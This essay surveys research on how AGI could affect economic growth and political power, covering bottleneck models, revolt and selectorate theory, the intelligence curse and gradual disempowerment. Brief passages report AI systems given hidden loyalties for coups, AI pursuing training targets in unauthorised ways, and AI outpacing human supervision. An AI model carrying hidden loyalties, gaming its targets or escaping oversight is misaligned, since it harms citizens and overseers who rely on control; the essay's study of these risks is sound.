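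AI may also be helping mostly with the easy part of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The Decoder describes a test in which METR gave six AI models the task from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made 82 successive improvements, which together made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent had taken them about 16 hours of work. The models started from one of the later records with up to 10,000 dollars of computing power, and made only small contributions.

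Even a loop that passed the threshold might leave GDP almost unchanged for a while. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is most likely to begin with tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much of the economy consists of other kinds of work. They suggest that small differences in skill between AI developers could still become large differences in power, and that political elites might gain a temporary advantage that they could use to capture institutions before those institutions adapt. If that happened, the political change would come before the economic one, even though the economic loop had caused it.

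### States, war, theft and consent

None of these models includes a government that can seize a data centre or an army that can bomb one. Sytsma states that the simulations leave out war and rivalry between countries and assume that AI agents do what people want. Restrepo describes a competitive market in which every owner receives what their property adds to output and nobody takes it away.

One could represent some political events by changing these numbers. In the economy that grows at 25 per cent a year, with Y/K at 1, a war that destroyed a further 20 per cent of equipment every year would raise d from 0.05 to 0.25 and cut growth to 5 per cent. Growth would also fall to 5 per cent if voters decided to spend most of the gains and invest only 10 per cent of output instead of 30. Theft would also discourage investment, because a thief can copy a trained model without paying to train it,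 and companies that expect to be robbed have less reason to pay for training.

Consent matters because data centres need land, electricity and permits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. In the models, investment turns into computing power without anyone's permission. Restrepo's zone without AGI also depends on consent, since its people must be able to keep their land when someone stronger wants it. He lists policing and national security among the work that computers would take over, but treats them like any other service, so his model does not address whose orders the machines would follow.

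Sytsma's figures suggest why governments might be in a hurry. In the median run, enabling AI agents to start multiplying themselves a year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP. But avoiding Agent World until 2045 would make sense if the safety gained were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of GDP, depending on how much risk people will accept. Sytsma considers that a low threshold when the danger is human extinction. The calculation is for a single planner in a single economy, though, and a government that feared a rival might rush ahead even if both countries would be better off waiting.

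## Why growth may stay moderate: bottlenecks, adoption and measurement

Cunningham and Restrepo assume that machines can do every kind of work. Growth looks quite different if people still do even a few kinds. Economists study that case by dividing production into tasks.

### When some tasks become free

In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model of AI in which production requires many tasks, each done by people or machines. Machines can fully replace people within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a bakery with unlimited dough and one small oven can bake only as much bread as the oven allows. Aghion and his colleagues concluded that such bottlenecks might restrain growth, though growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

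Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write this kind of model as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of each task and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, total output can't exceed the output of the scarcest task, even with an infinite amount of everything else.

The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 1/2, because both exponents become −1. Suppose the tasks that AI can take over account for 30 per cent of spending and the remaining tasks for 70 per cent. Let X and Z be the output of the two groups, measured so that X, Z and Y all equal 1 today. Then

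1/Y = 0.3/X + 0.7/Z

If AI makes the first group free, X grows without limit and 0.3/X falls towards zero. Output then rises towards 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times its old level. This 43 per cent gain happens only once, even though the first group made up almost a third of what the economy pays for and is now in unlimited supply.

The gain is larger if the people who lost their old tasks move to the others. If labour is the only input and they are as good as the people already there, Z also rises to 1/0.7. The last term then falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and output rises to 1/0.49, or 2.04 times its old level. The same calculation works for other shares:

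| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the gain from automation comes at the end. If workers move to the tasks that have not been automated, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output by as much as all the earlier automation did.

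These are changes in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. Doubling output takes growth of about 3.5 per cent a year over 20 years, or about 19 per cent a year over four. The choice of σ matters even more, because if σ were 1, as in the formula with exponents of 1/3 and 2/3, making any group of tasks free would make output infinite.

### Weak links

Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". His example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) is that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

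Jones and Tonetti tested this idea against American history. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gains come later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between then and 2023.

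Jones and Tonetti then used the model to project future growth, with automation producing more ideas and those ideas producing more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when the last weak links disappear.

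These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and they identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also base the pace of automation on past decades. Someone who expects AI to take over most office work within ten years could reject that input and still accept the rest of the model.

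Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more basic criticism that new ideas in the model improve all tasks generically, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This seems right for many tasks. In the example above, once 90 per cent of the old spending has become free, the remaining tasks absorb all the income in the economy, and whoever automated one of them would make a fortune. But money is less useful against a bottleneck that comes from a law or from what customers like.

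Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* also models tasks as poor substitutes, but its growth rates are much higher. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 per cent. This surprised Epoch AI's researchers, and the timing depends on how easily one task can replace another (σ). The result is consistent with the worked example, in which automating 30 per cent of tasks over about four years would also produce growth near 20 per cent. So people who agree that weak links exist can still disagree about growth by a factor of ten, depending on the σ and the speed of automation they assume.

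### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about how rich we will be before thinking about growth rates. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. By this measure, their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent is already a huge change. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey in which economists forecast lower growth, 3.5 per cent by 2050, even assuming extremely rapid AI progress.

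Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth. They object that this happens within 10 to 15 years only if five assumptions all hold:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, and don't shift their money to messy jobs, scarce materials or human company.
- Somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
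- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the economy's value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

Long lists of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The five conditions here are not independent, since an AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time. The fifth is also not strictly necessary, because with cheap enough AI workers an economy can grow at 25 per cent a year by investing alone, as the s(Y/K) − d calculation showed.

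The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Even inside AI companies, real work is messier than test questions. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on benchmarks with the length of research task that AI reliably completes at OpenAI and Google. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap is this large at the companies that build the systems, it will probably be larger at a hospital or a building firm.

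The evidence on research is more favourable to fast growth. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running short of computing power for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, though computing power could still become a limit later. However, AI research is only one industry, and Benjamin Jones (2025, cited in Jones and Tonetti) suggested that bottlenecks could limit growth even if AI automated research in general.

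The third assumption sounds odd because economists usually expect an economy that can produce more to find buyers. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas explains how demand might fall short. On an imaginary island, people catch fish and pick coconuts, and each owner of the equipment wants no more than ten of each. Once machines do both jobs, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners together want only 200 units, so full automation reduces output to that level, although the machines could produce 10,000.

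The island example assumes that the owners want nothing else. Real owners might order yachts, rockets or more data centres, in which case output would keep growing and would consist of what owners like. Redistribution would also sustain demand, since workers with money would buy fish. So the example is more a reason to ask who would have the income than a forecast of falling GDP.

Weak links also make an economy vulnerable to cyber attacks. Jones observes that damaging one link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology lab. An attacker needs to break only one link, whereas AI has to improve nearly all of them to raise output a great deal. Weak links therefore make a modest economic change likely, but they could also bring an early change in security, because the power to do harm could grow long before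 GDP does.

Moll and Imas also deny that AI is like dropping a million new workers into the economy. Their assumptions imply two differences. A million new people could take whichever jobs were still scarce, including messy and physical ones, while AI can add labour only to the tasks it has learned. New people would also spend their wages. AGI with robots would remove the first difference, but the second would remain unless the owners of AI spent the money that would have gone to those workers.

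Moll has bet money on his view, though Imas is not part of the bet. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Moll put up 40,000 dollars against 10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho put up 200,000 against a total of 50,000 from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even with a 20 per cent chance of winning. The terms exclude a rebound from a recession and count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

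The bet is stronger evidence of what these people believe than its outcome will be for or against the theory. Moll wins whether growth peaks at 14 per cent or never exceeds 1 per cent, so a win would not confirm the baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. It would also leave open what happens in the later part of the 10 to 15 years that he and Imas discuss.

### Bottlenecks that would survive AGI

Cunningham would not count a system as AGI if some essential task still needed a human. By that definition, the slow growth that Jones and Tonetti describe would occur in the decades before AGI, because it comes from tasks that only people can perform.

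Cunningham uses an older model by Charles Jones to describe the world after AGI. In this model, productivity growth is a fixed fraction of the growth rate of research labour, so if AI raised that rate from 5 to 100 per cent a year, productivity would grow 20 times as fast.

Cunningham's definition is less useful where machines could do a task but something else prevents them. A new medicine may have to stay in patients' bodies for years before anyone knows whether it is safe, and an AI that can do everything a human doctor can do would have to wait just as long. Laws that require a human signature would not lapse automatically when machines become able to sign, and AGI would not create more land.

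Checking AI's work is a harder case. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes measurable work almost free, growth becomes limited by people's capacity to verify what the machines have done. If machines couldn't do this checking, Cunningham could say that AGI had not arrived. But people might insist on doing it even if machines were equally good, because they don't trust one AI to audit another. The bottleneck would then be a choice that reduced output. Companies and governments would be under pressure to let machines do the checking, which would raise output at the expense of human control.

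Customers may also value some goods and services partly because a person provides them, such as a ballet or a coffee from a favourite barista. Imas calls this the relational sector, and he told Patel in 2026 that human involvement may be what stays scarce. A ballet audience, for example, might not pay to see a robot dance, even with perfect technique.

The effect on growth depends on the share of spending that goes to human-made services. Suppose that share is 80 per cent, and these services grow by 1 per cent a year while automated goods grow by 30 per cent. The economy then grows by 6.8 per cent. If automated goods become so cheap that the human share rises to 95 per cent, growth falls to about 2.5 per cent, even though the machines are improving as fast as before.

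Patel doubted that the human share could stay large. People who pay each other for coffee and ballet also spend some of their money on machine-made goods. Little of that money comes back to them, because machines that build factories for other machines don't buy coffee. Imas replied that such forecasts can be wrong. Around 1820, the economist David Ricardo feared that machines would leave workers unemployed. Machines did take the jobs he had in mind, but automated goods became cheap, people spent the savings on services, and the share of working-age Americans with jobs is now close to its record. Imas doesn't claim that this will happen again. He says economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to tell.

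Patel's argument is strongest when most income goes to owners who reinvest it in factories and chips. That investment counts in GDP, so the relational sector could shrink as a share of the economy even if every consumer preferred human baristas. The sector's size therefore depends on who receives the income as well as on what consumers prefer.

### Slow adoption

Even if AI could do every task, organisations would still have to adopt it. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, stresses that much of the American economy is inefficient, run by government or subsidised by it, and under little pressure to adopt anything new. These sectors also tend to take a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper, an effect economists call cost disease, so they would make up more of the economy as AI improves.

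In some kinds of work, the worst performer determines how well the whole team does, as when one weak defender lets the opposing basketball team keep scoring. Economists call this the O-ring model. Cowen also argues that the weakest member of a team of people and AI will soon be a human, so much of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste.

People can expect AI to have a very large effect without expecting explosive growth. In Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Luis Garicano says AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one. But he rejects the growth rates that many in Silicon Valley predict, because he expects bottlenecks such as clinical trials to hold the economy back.

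The O-ring argument has a weakness, though. If people are the worst performers, a company has a strong reason to remove them, and a new company could start without any, so it would have no internal opposition to overcome. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged that none decisively ruled it out. Entirely automated firms could spread quickly in software or advertising, but they would have more trouble in health care, education and government, where newcomers need licences or can't compete at all.

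Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, developed the slow view furthest in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In a companion piece, Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb clearly worked, and its use soon helped to end a war and reorder world politics. They expect AGI to have no such moment, because an AI system becomes productive only after people develop many complementary inventions, which happens at the speed of human institutions. Cowen agrees that past technologies usually spread more slowly than sophisticated observers expected, with electricity taking up to forty years, but he thinks AI will spread faster.

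Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to power. They distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to control. This is a good reply to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent program would take charge automatically, but a weaker one to the worry that a small group of people could use AI to gain power, since a president or general who wants more control can connect the system and give it that control.

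In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, produced the lowest well-known estimate of AI's economic effect. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI could affect by the savings on each. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the early studies covered tasks that are easy to learn.

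Aghion and Bunel (2024) replied to Acemoglu within months in *AI and Growth*. By comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions, they estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also applied Acemoglu's formula to their own reading of the evidence and, as Jones and Tonetti report, got about 0.7 points a year, roughly ten times his figure. The formula evidently gives very different answers depending on how the evidence is read. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) still compared Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.1 points a year with a forecast of 7 per cent growth from the investment manager ARK Invest.

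Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered what the AI of 2024 would do to particular tasks by 2034 and did not model AGI. In an October 2026 exchange, collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he called AI "potentially very important and transformative". He argued that the direction of such an important technology should be decided democratically, not by experts and competing companies alone. He also suspects that AI companies are producing "distorted intelligence", which pursues its training targets in unauthorised ways and becomes brittle as people demand more of it. None of this requires a higher growth forecast, since someone can expect AI to add little to productivity and still think that control of it is among the most important political questions.

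### When GDP misses the change

The growth rate may be a poor measure of how much the economy changes. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in output of each good, weighted by its share of spending. When a good becomes very cheap, its weight can fall, and further improvements then barely affect measured growth.

The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote with Patel about capital, gives an extreme example. At first people consume a single good, whose output grows by 2 per cent a year. Then a technological advance automates its production and also makes a second good possible. Each time the quantity of the first good doubles, the amount people would pay for one more unit of it halves. Each extra unit of the second good is worth as much as the one before.

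The economy gets 30 per cent better at making both goods each year for about 16 years. People already have as much of the first good as they want at its price, so all the additional capacity goes into making the second. By the end, they consume one unit of the first good and 66 of the second, and 1/67 of their spending goes on the first.

Now suppose that progress on the second good stops while output of the first doubles every year. Because the value of a unit halves whenever the quantity doubles, spending on the first good remains at 1/67 of the total. Measured growth is therefore

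(1/67) × 100% + (66/67) × 0% ≈ 1.5% a year

Without the second good, statisticians would have reported growth of 100 per cent a year. The second good made people much better off, but it reduced measured growth to below its rate before the technological advance.

This resembles cost disease, but cost disease requires some existing good to stay hard to produce, so anyone who expects full automation can dismiss it. Trammell's slow-improving good is a new one, which could appear even after machines have automated everything people make today. If inventors kept introducing goods that were slow to improve at first, every good might eventually become abundant without GDP ever growing fast.

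Trammell doesn't regard this as a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would more likely than not push the growth of world output above 10 per cent a year eventually, but that a huge increase in what people can produce doesn't guarantee it. If the goods that improve fastest keep losing weight in measured output, growth can stay steady through a great deal of upheaval. This may help explain something that puzzles Cowen, who notes that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 per cent although life has changed enormously since 1600.

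Ordinary accounting problems add to the uncertainty. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), GDP data can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they include enormous spending on equipment, and can understate the productivity gains that spread to other industries. Companies also often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, although the model is an asset they will keep using. Published figures could therefore be too high during years of heavy construction and too low later.

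Growth of 2 or 3 per cent would therefore fit both a world in which AI turned out to be a minor tool and one in which machines made nearly everything and people spent their money on whatever remained scarce. Telling the two apart would require other figures, such as energy use, the labour share or the proportion of tasks that machines perform. Trammell says that people often use growth forecasts as a stand-in for how far AI could disrupt world politics, and that he once thought the two were more closely linked than he does now.

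For the same reason, moderate growth is not evidence that power will shift, and it might even be evidence against it. In the example where 30 per cent of tasks become free, all the income goes to the workers who do the remaining 70 per cent, and their average pay doubles. Employers and rulers who depend on those workers can't ignore them. But growth could be just as moderate because patients prefer human nurses or because drug trials take years. A government that relied on machines for policing and tax collection would not become dependent on its citizens again just because they preferred humans for some services.

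## Why rulers need people, and what changes if they do not

In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) distinguish de jure from de facto political power. De jure power comes from institutions such as elections, while de facto power comes from what a group can do to everyone else by force if policy goes against it. Before Britain's First Reform Act of 1832, fewer than 10 per cent of adults could vote, so most people had only de facto power. The worry with AGI is the reverse, that citizens might keep their votes for a while but be unable to do much to anyone who took those votes away.

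### When revolt pays

*Our Workhorse Models*, from the same book, reduces the threat of revolution to a single condition. A rich elite gets a share θ of national income, and everyone else gets 1 − θ. If the citizens revolt and win, they take everything, but the upheaval destroys a share μ of output, which leaves them with 1 − μ. Revolt therefore pays when

θ > μ

Citizens gain from a revolt only if the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output the revolt would destroy. If the elite gets 40 units out of 100 and a revolt would destroy 50, the citizens would go from 60 units to 50, so they don't revolt. If AGI then moves income from workers to owners until the elite gets 90 units, the same revolt would raise the citizens' income from 10 units to 50.

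An elite facing unrest can promise to tax itself more, but it may cut the tax again once the crowds have gone. Giving people the vote is more convincing, because it lets them set taxes in later years too. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains the voting reforms of the nineteenth century this way. In its model, the elite can also use force, and it compares what it would lose by doing so with what it would lose under democracy.

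Suppose an elite makes up a tenth of the population and gets half of all income. The threat of revolt is real, nobody believes the elite's promises, and repression would cost it 40 per cent of its income. In a democracy, voters would tax everyone at 40 per cent and share the proceeds equally. Ignoring waste, the elite would pay 20 of every 100 units of total income and get 4 back, losing 32 per cent of its own income. That is less than repression would cost, so the elite gives people the vote. Now suppose the elite's share of total income rises to 90 per cent. Voters have more to gain from taxing, so suppose they would choose a rate of 65 per cent. The elite would lose about 58 per cent of its income, which is more than repression would cost, so it uses the army to stop the revolt instead.

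The model therefore predicts democratisation only at middling levels of inequality. In a very equal society nobody threatens to revolt, and in a very unequal one the elite would rather fight than democratise. The book's examples of very unequal societies include Paraguay and El Salvador, where dictators used repression to stay in power for nearly the whole twentieth century.

AGI could change this calculation in two ways. Restrepo's model predicts a falling labour share, which would make revolt more attractive. Automated police and armies would make repression cheaper and revolt less likely to succeed. If machines cut the cost of repression from 40 per cent of the elite's income to 5 per cent, the elite chooses repression in both examples, even the one where everyone else still earns half of the national income. So cheap repression is a danger even if AI never takes most people's jobs.

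The basic model also assumes that repression always works, but real dictators can't count on that. In December 1989 the Ceaușescu regime in Romania used the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides. Machines that obeyed every order would make the assumption more accurate. They might also raise μ, since rebels who captured a data centre could find that its owners had locked or erased the AI models inside.

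Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson concentrate on inequality and set aside the problem of getting people to act together. People who share an interest in a revolt won't necessarily join one. Acemoglu and Robinson's book does discuss how each citizen would rather let others take the risk, and how rebel leaders try to overcome this with ideology or by rewarding only those who join. But its main results assume that the leaders succeed. If Apolte is right, mass poverty caused by AGI would be less likely to start a revolution than θ > μ suggests. Surveillance would matter more, because rulers can use it to catch people while they are still organising.

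The threat of revolt can affect policy even when nobody is revolting. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), the elite always concedes just enough to prevent a revolution. The paper cites Aidt and Jensen's finding that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when signs of revolutionary danger rose. It also cites Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was competing with. So popular leverage may have mattered even during decades of calm, and people could lose it without noticing until the concessions stopped.

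### Whose support a ruler has to buy

Rulers also have to worry about the people around them. Sonin (2026), in a survey of research on dictatorships, lists palace coups and the breakdown of the ruler's coalition alongside mass protests. The best-known account of such coalitions is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in a 2003 book. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of that group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a simple two-party election, it is about half the voters, while in a military dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers.

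The size of the coalition affects how a leader spends money. A dictator with 2 billion dollars a year to spend on staying in power could give 5,000 supporters 400,000 dollars each. A leader who needed 10 million supporters could give them only 200 dollars each, and would do better to spend the money on hospitals or honest courts that everyone can use. A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also more loyal, because a member who defects may not get a place in the next leader's coalition.

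In these terms, AGI is dangerous because it could remove people from the coalition. Suppose a regime depends on 100,000 soldiers and police officers, and spends its $2 billion paying them $20,000 each. If machines let it manage with 5,000, it can pay each of them twenty times as much. Those 5,000 are a bottleneck, like the last human tasks in the growth models, and each has more leverage than before. The other 95,000 lose their leverage, and so do the families and neighbours they would have been reluctant to shoot at.

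Dictators currently accept less competent officials in order to get loyal ones. Sonin describes how they give loyalists jobs that need skill, and restrict the media even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. If an AI official were both skilled and obedient, dictators would not have to choose between competence and loyalty.

Selectorate theory gives less reason to worry about a working democracy, where the size of the coalition a leader needs depends on election rules. A government could replace every clerk with a machine and still need just as many votes. The danger arises if someone who wants to break those rules no longer needs the clerks' help.

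### The resource curse and the intelligence curse

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Many such countries have bad governments and poor populations, a pattern known as the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, but nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

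In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AGI would give companies and other governments the incentives of an oil state. They say powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes workers gains from building schools and roads because these make the workers more productive.

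Like oil, AGI would take enormous capital to develop, and the income would go to a few owners. Once most revenue came from machines, educating people would no longer be profitable. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always wanted human teachers, someone would still need a reason to fund the school. They also expect competition between countries to discourage generosity, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that didn't.

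Rich countries' governments still rely heavily on taxing work. According to Transformer, taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of Britain's. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil. They suggest watching for when rich countries' accounts begin to look like those of resource states.

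Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help people after AGI, because a government with good surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear from a revolt.

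Norway is the most hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. The Intelligence Curse also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had strong democracies did not. The countries most likely to build AGI include some with strong democracies and some without. A strong democracy might stay democratic, as Norway did, but AGI could make soldiers and tax officials unnecessary, which oil never did.

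Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who tracked countries as far back as 1800, reported in 2011 that relying on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared after the 1970s, once governments had taken over oil industries from foreign companies. If they are right, it matters a great deal who collects the money. Income from AI would go first to private companies, as oil income once did, and a government that had to bargain with them for revenue would be in a weaker position than a Gulf monarch.

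The oil analogy can also understate how much AI could change. Oil money pays for soldiers, but AI might replace them, which would remove a check on rulers that remains in even the richest oil states.

Drago and Laine also make an argument that doesn't depend on oil, drawing on work by MacInnes and colleagues about competition between states in the chapter on the social contract. A state can keep only institutions that let it compete with its rivals, and new technology changes which ones do. Bronze weapons were scarce and favoured a small warrior elite, but iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power spread out again. In the industrial age, the strongest states needed educated workers who were free to invent things. If the strongest states of the AGI age need only data centres, a government that spends heavily on its people could be at a disadvantage, even if it means well.

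### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion without assuming greedy rulers or any sudden advance in AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these systems need human work and cooperation to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

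On one account, states depend on people for taxes, security forces and law. A state that gets its revenue from AI profits has less reason to make its citizens productive. Human police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and they come from families that a government has to avoid antagonising too much. Judges and officials use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems wrote and interpreted legislation, the law could become so complicated that people would need another AI to find out what their rights were.

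This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that keep human managers lose customers to firms that don't, and a ministry that hands its paperwork to AI saves money. Companies that profit from the change can then buy political influence, as in Stiglitz's cycle, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably with little crime and good public services, and they still hold elections, but these decide very little. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

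Drago and Laine worry about a few people who control the machines. Kulveit and colleagues think those few might lose control as well, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this loss of control, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

Their argument relies heavily on competition. This is convincing for software firms and for armies in wartime, but much of government faces hardly any competition. A tax office can keep its human staff for thirty years without going bankrupt. Cowen made the same point about the American economy when he predicted slow adoption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in such scenarios, which is that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence.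 Mass unemployment or a constitutional crisis caused by the technology might also disrupt the building of chip factories and power stations, and so slow its progress.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) doubts that there would necessarily be a boom. He explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, and describes three ways AI could amplify political change. In the first, a few AI companies take over much of the world economy with the support of governments desperate for growth. The companies could then cut a country off from systems it relied on. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, though the power to stop work would belong to owners instead of workers.

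The second danger is that elites no longer depend on everyone else. Carvalho points out that advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolutions, and he expects elites to have reasons to dismantle them once they need neither workers nor soldiers. The third danger is that people stop learning difficult skills because machines will always be better, so human productivity collapses and GDP could even shrink. Carvalho's main remedy is competition policy, but he notes that only the first danger depends on whether a few companies can keep their lead.

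### Coups with fewer accomplices

A coup normally requires many people to cooperate, or at least to stay out of the way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about AI that companies use internally before releasing it, distinguishes deliberate seizures of power from accidental ones. In a deliberate seizure, someone uses a company's AI systems to take over the state. In an accidental one, a government comes to depend on those systems for critical work, and power moves to whoever controls them.

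In their 2025 report "AI-Enabled Coups", Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three general ways to deliberately seize power. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems personally loyal to them. Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. All three remove the need to persuade large numbers of people.

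An army of machines also creates a new danger for its owner, because an enemy could hack it and take control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a cyber attack can transfer an enemy's military power to the attacker, whereas a bomb only destroys it. A ruler who no longer feared mutiny would have to guard against this kind of theft, and might keep some human soldiers for that reason.

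These routes have fairly obvious countermeasures. Armies could buy systems that refuse unlawful orders, let outside inspectors check for hidden loyalties, and make sure that more than one institution can use the best models. But somebody has to insist on these measures before the machines are in place, and the people best placed to do so may have the most to gain from an army loyal to them personally.

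### Votes, property and paid work

There are several arguments that people would still keep power even if AI could do most work. One is that they could still vote. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor pose a military threat. This counts against the claim that governments look after only those who bring in revenue. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after AGI, because today's pensioners have working children and vote in elections run by human officials.

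People might also keep the vote while elites shape what they want to vote for. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites that need majority support and can pay to change public opinion, which they do more often as AI makes persuasion cheaper. A single elite does best when opinion is split nearly in half, because a small push can then swing the majority its way. With two rival elites the result is uncertain, since a public that is easy to win over is also easy for the other side to win back. Competition between parties therefore offers some protection, though the model doesn't guarantee that it will be enough.

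Another reply is that people will own shares in the companies that own the machines. *Guarding the Guardians* gives a reason to think their property would be safe. In its model, rulers who want investment must share power to convince investors that nobody will seize what they build. Rulers share power more widely as investment becomes more profitable, which could explain why parliaments and independent courts developed. AGI might make investment extremely profitable. But these rulers share power to reassure people who have something to invest, so a family with no savings would gain little.

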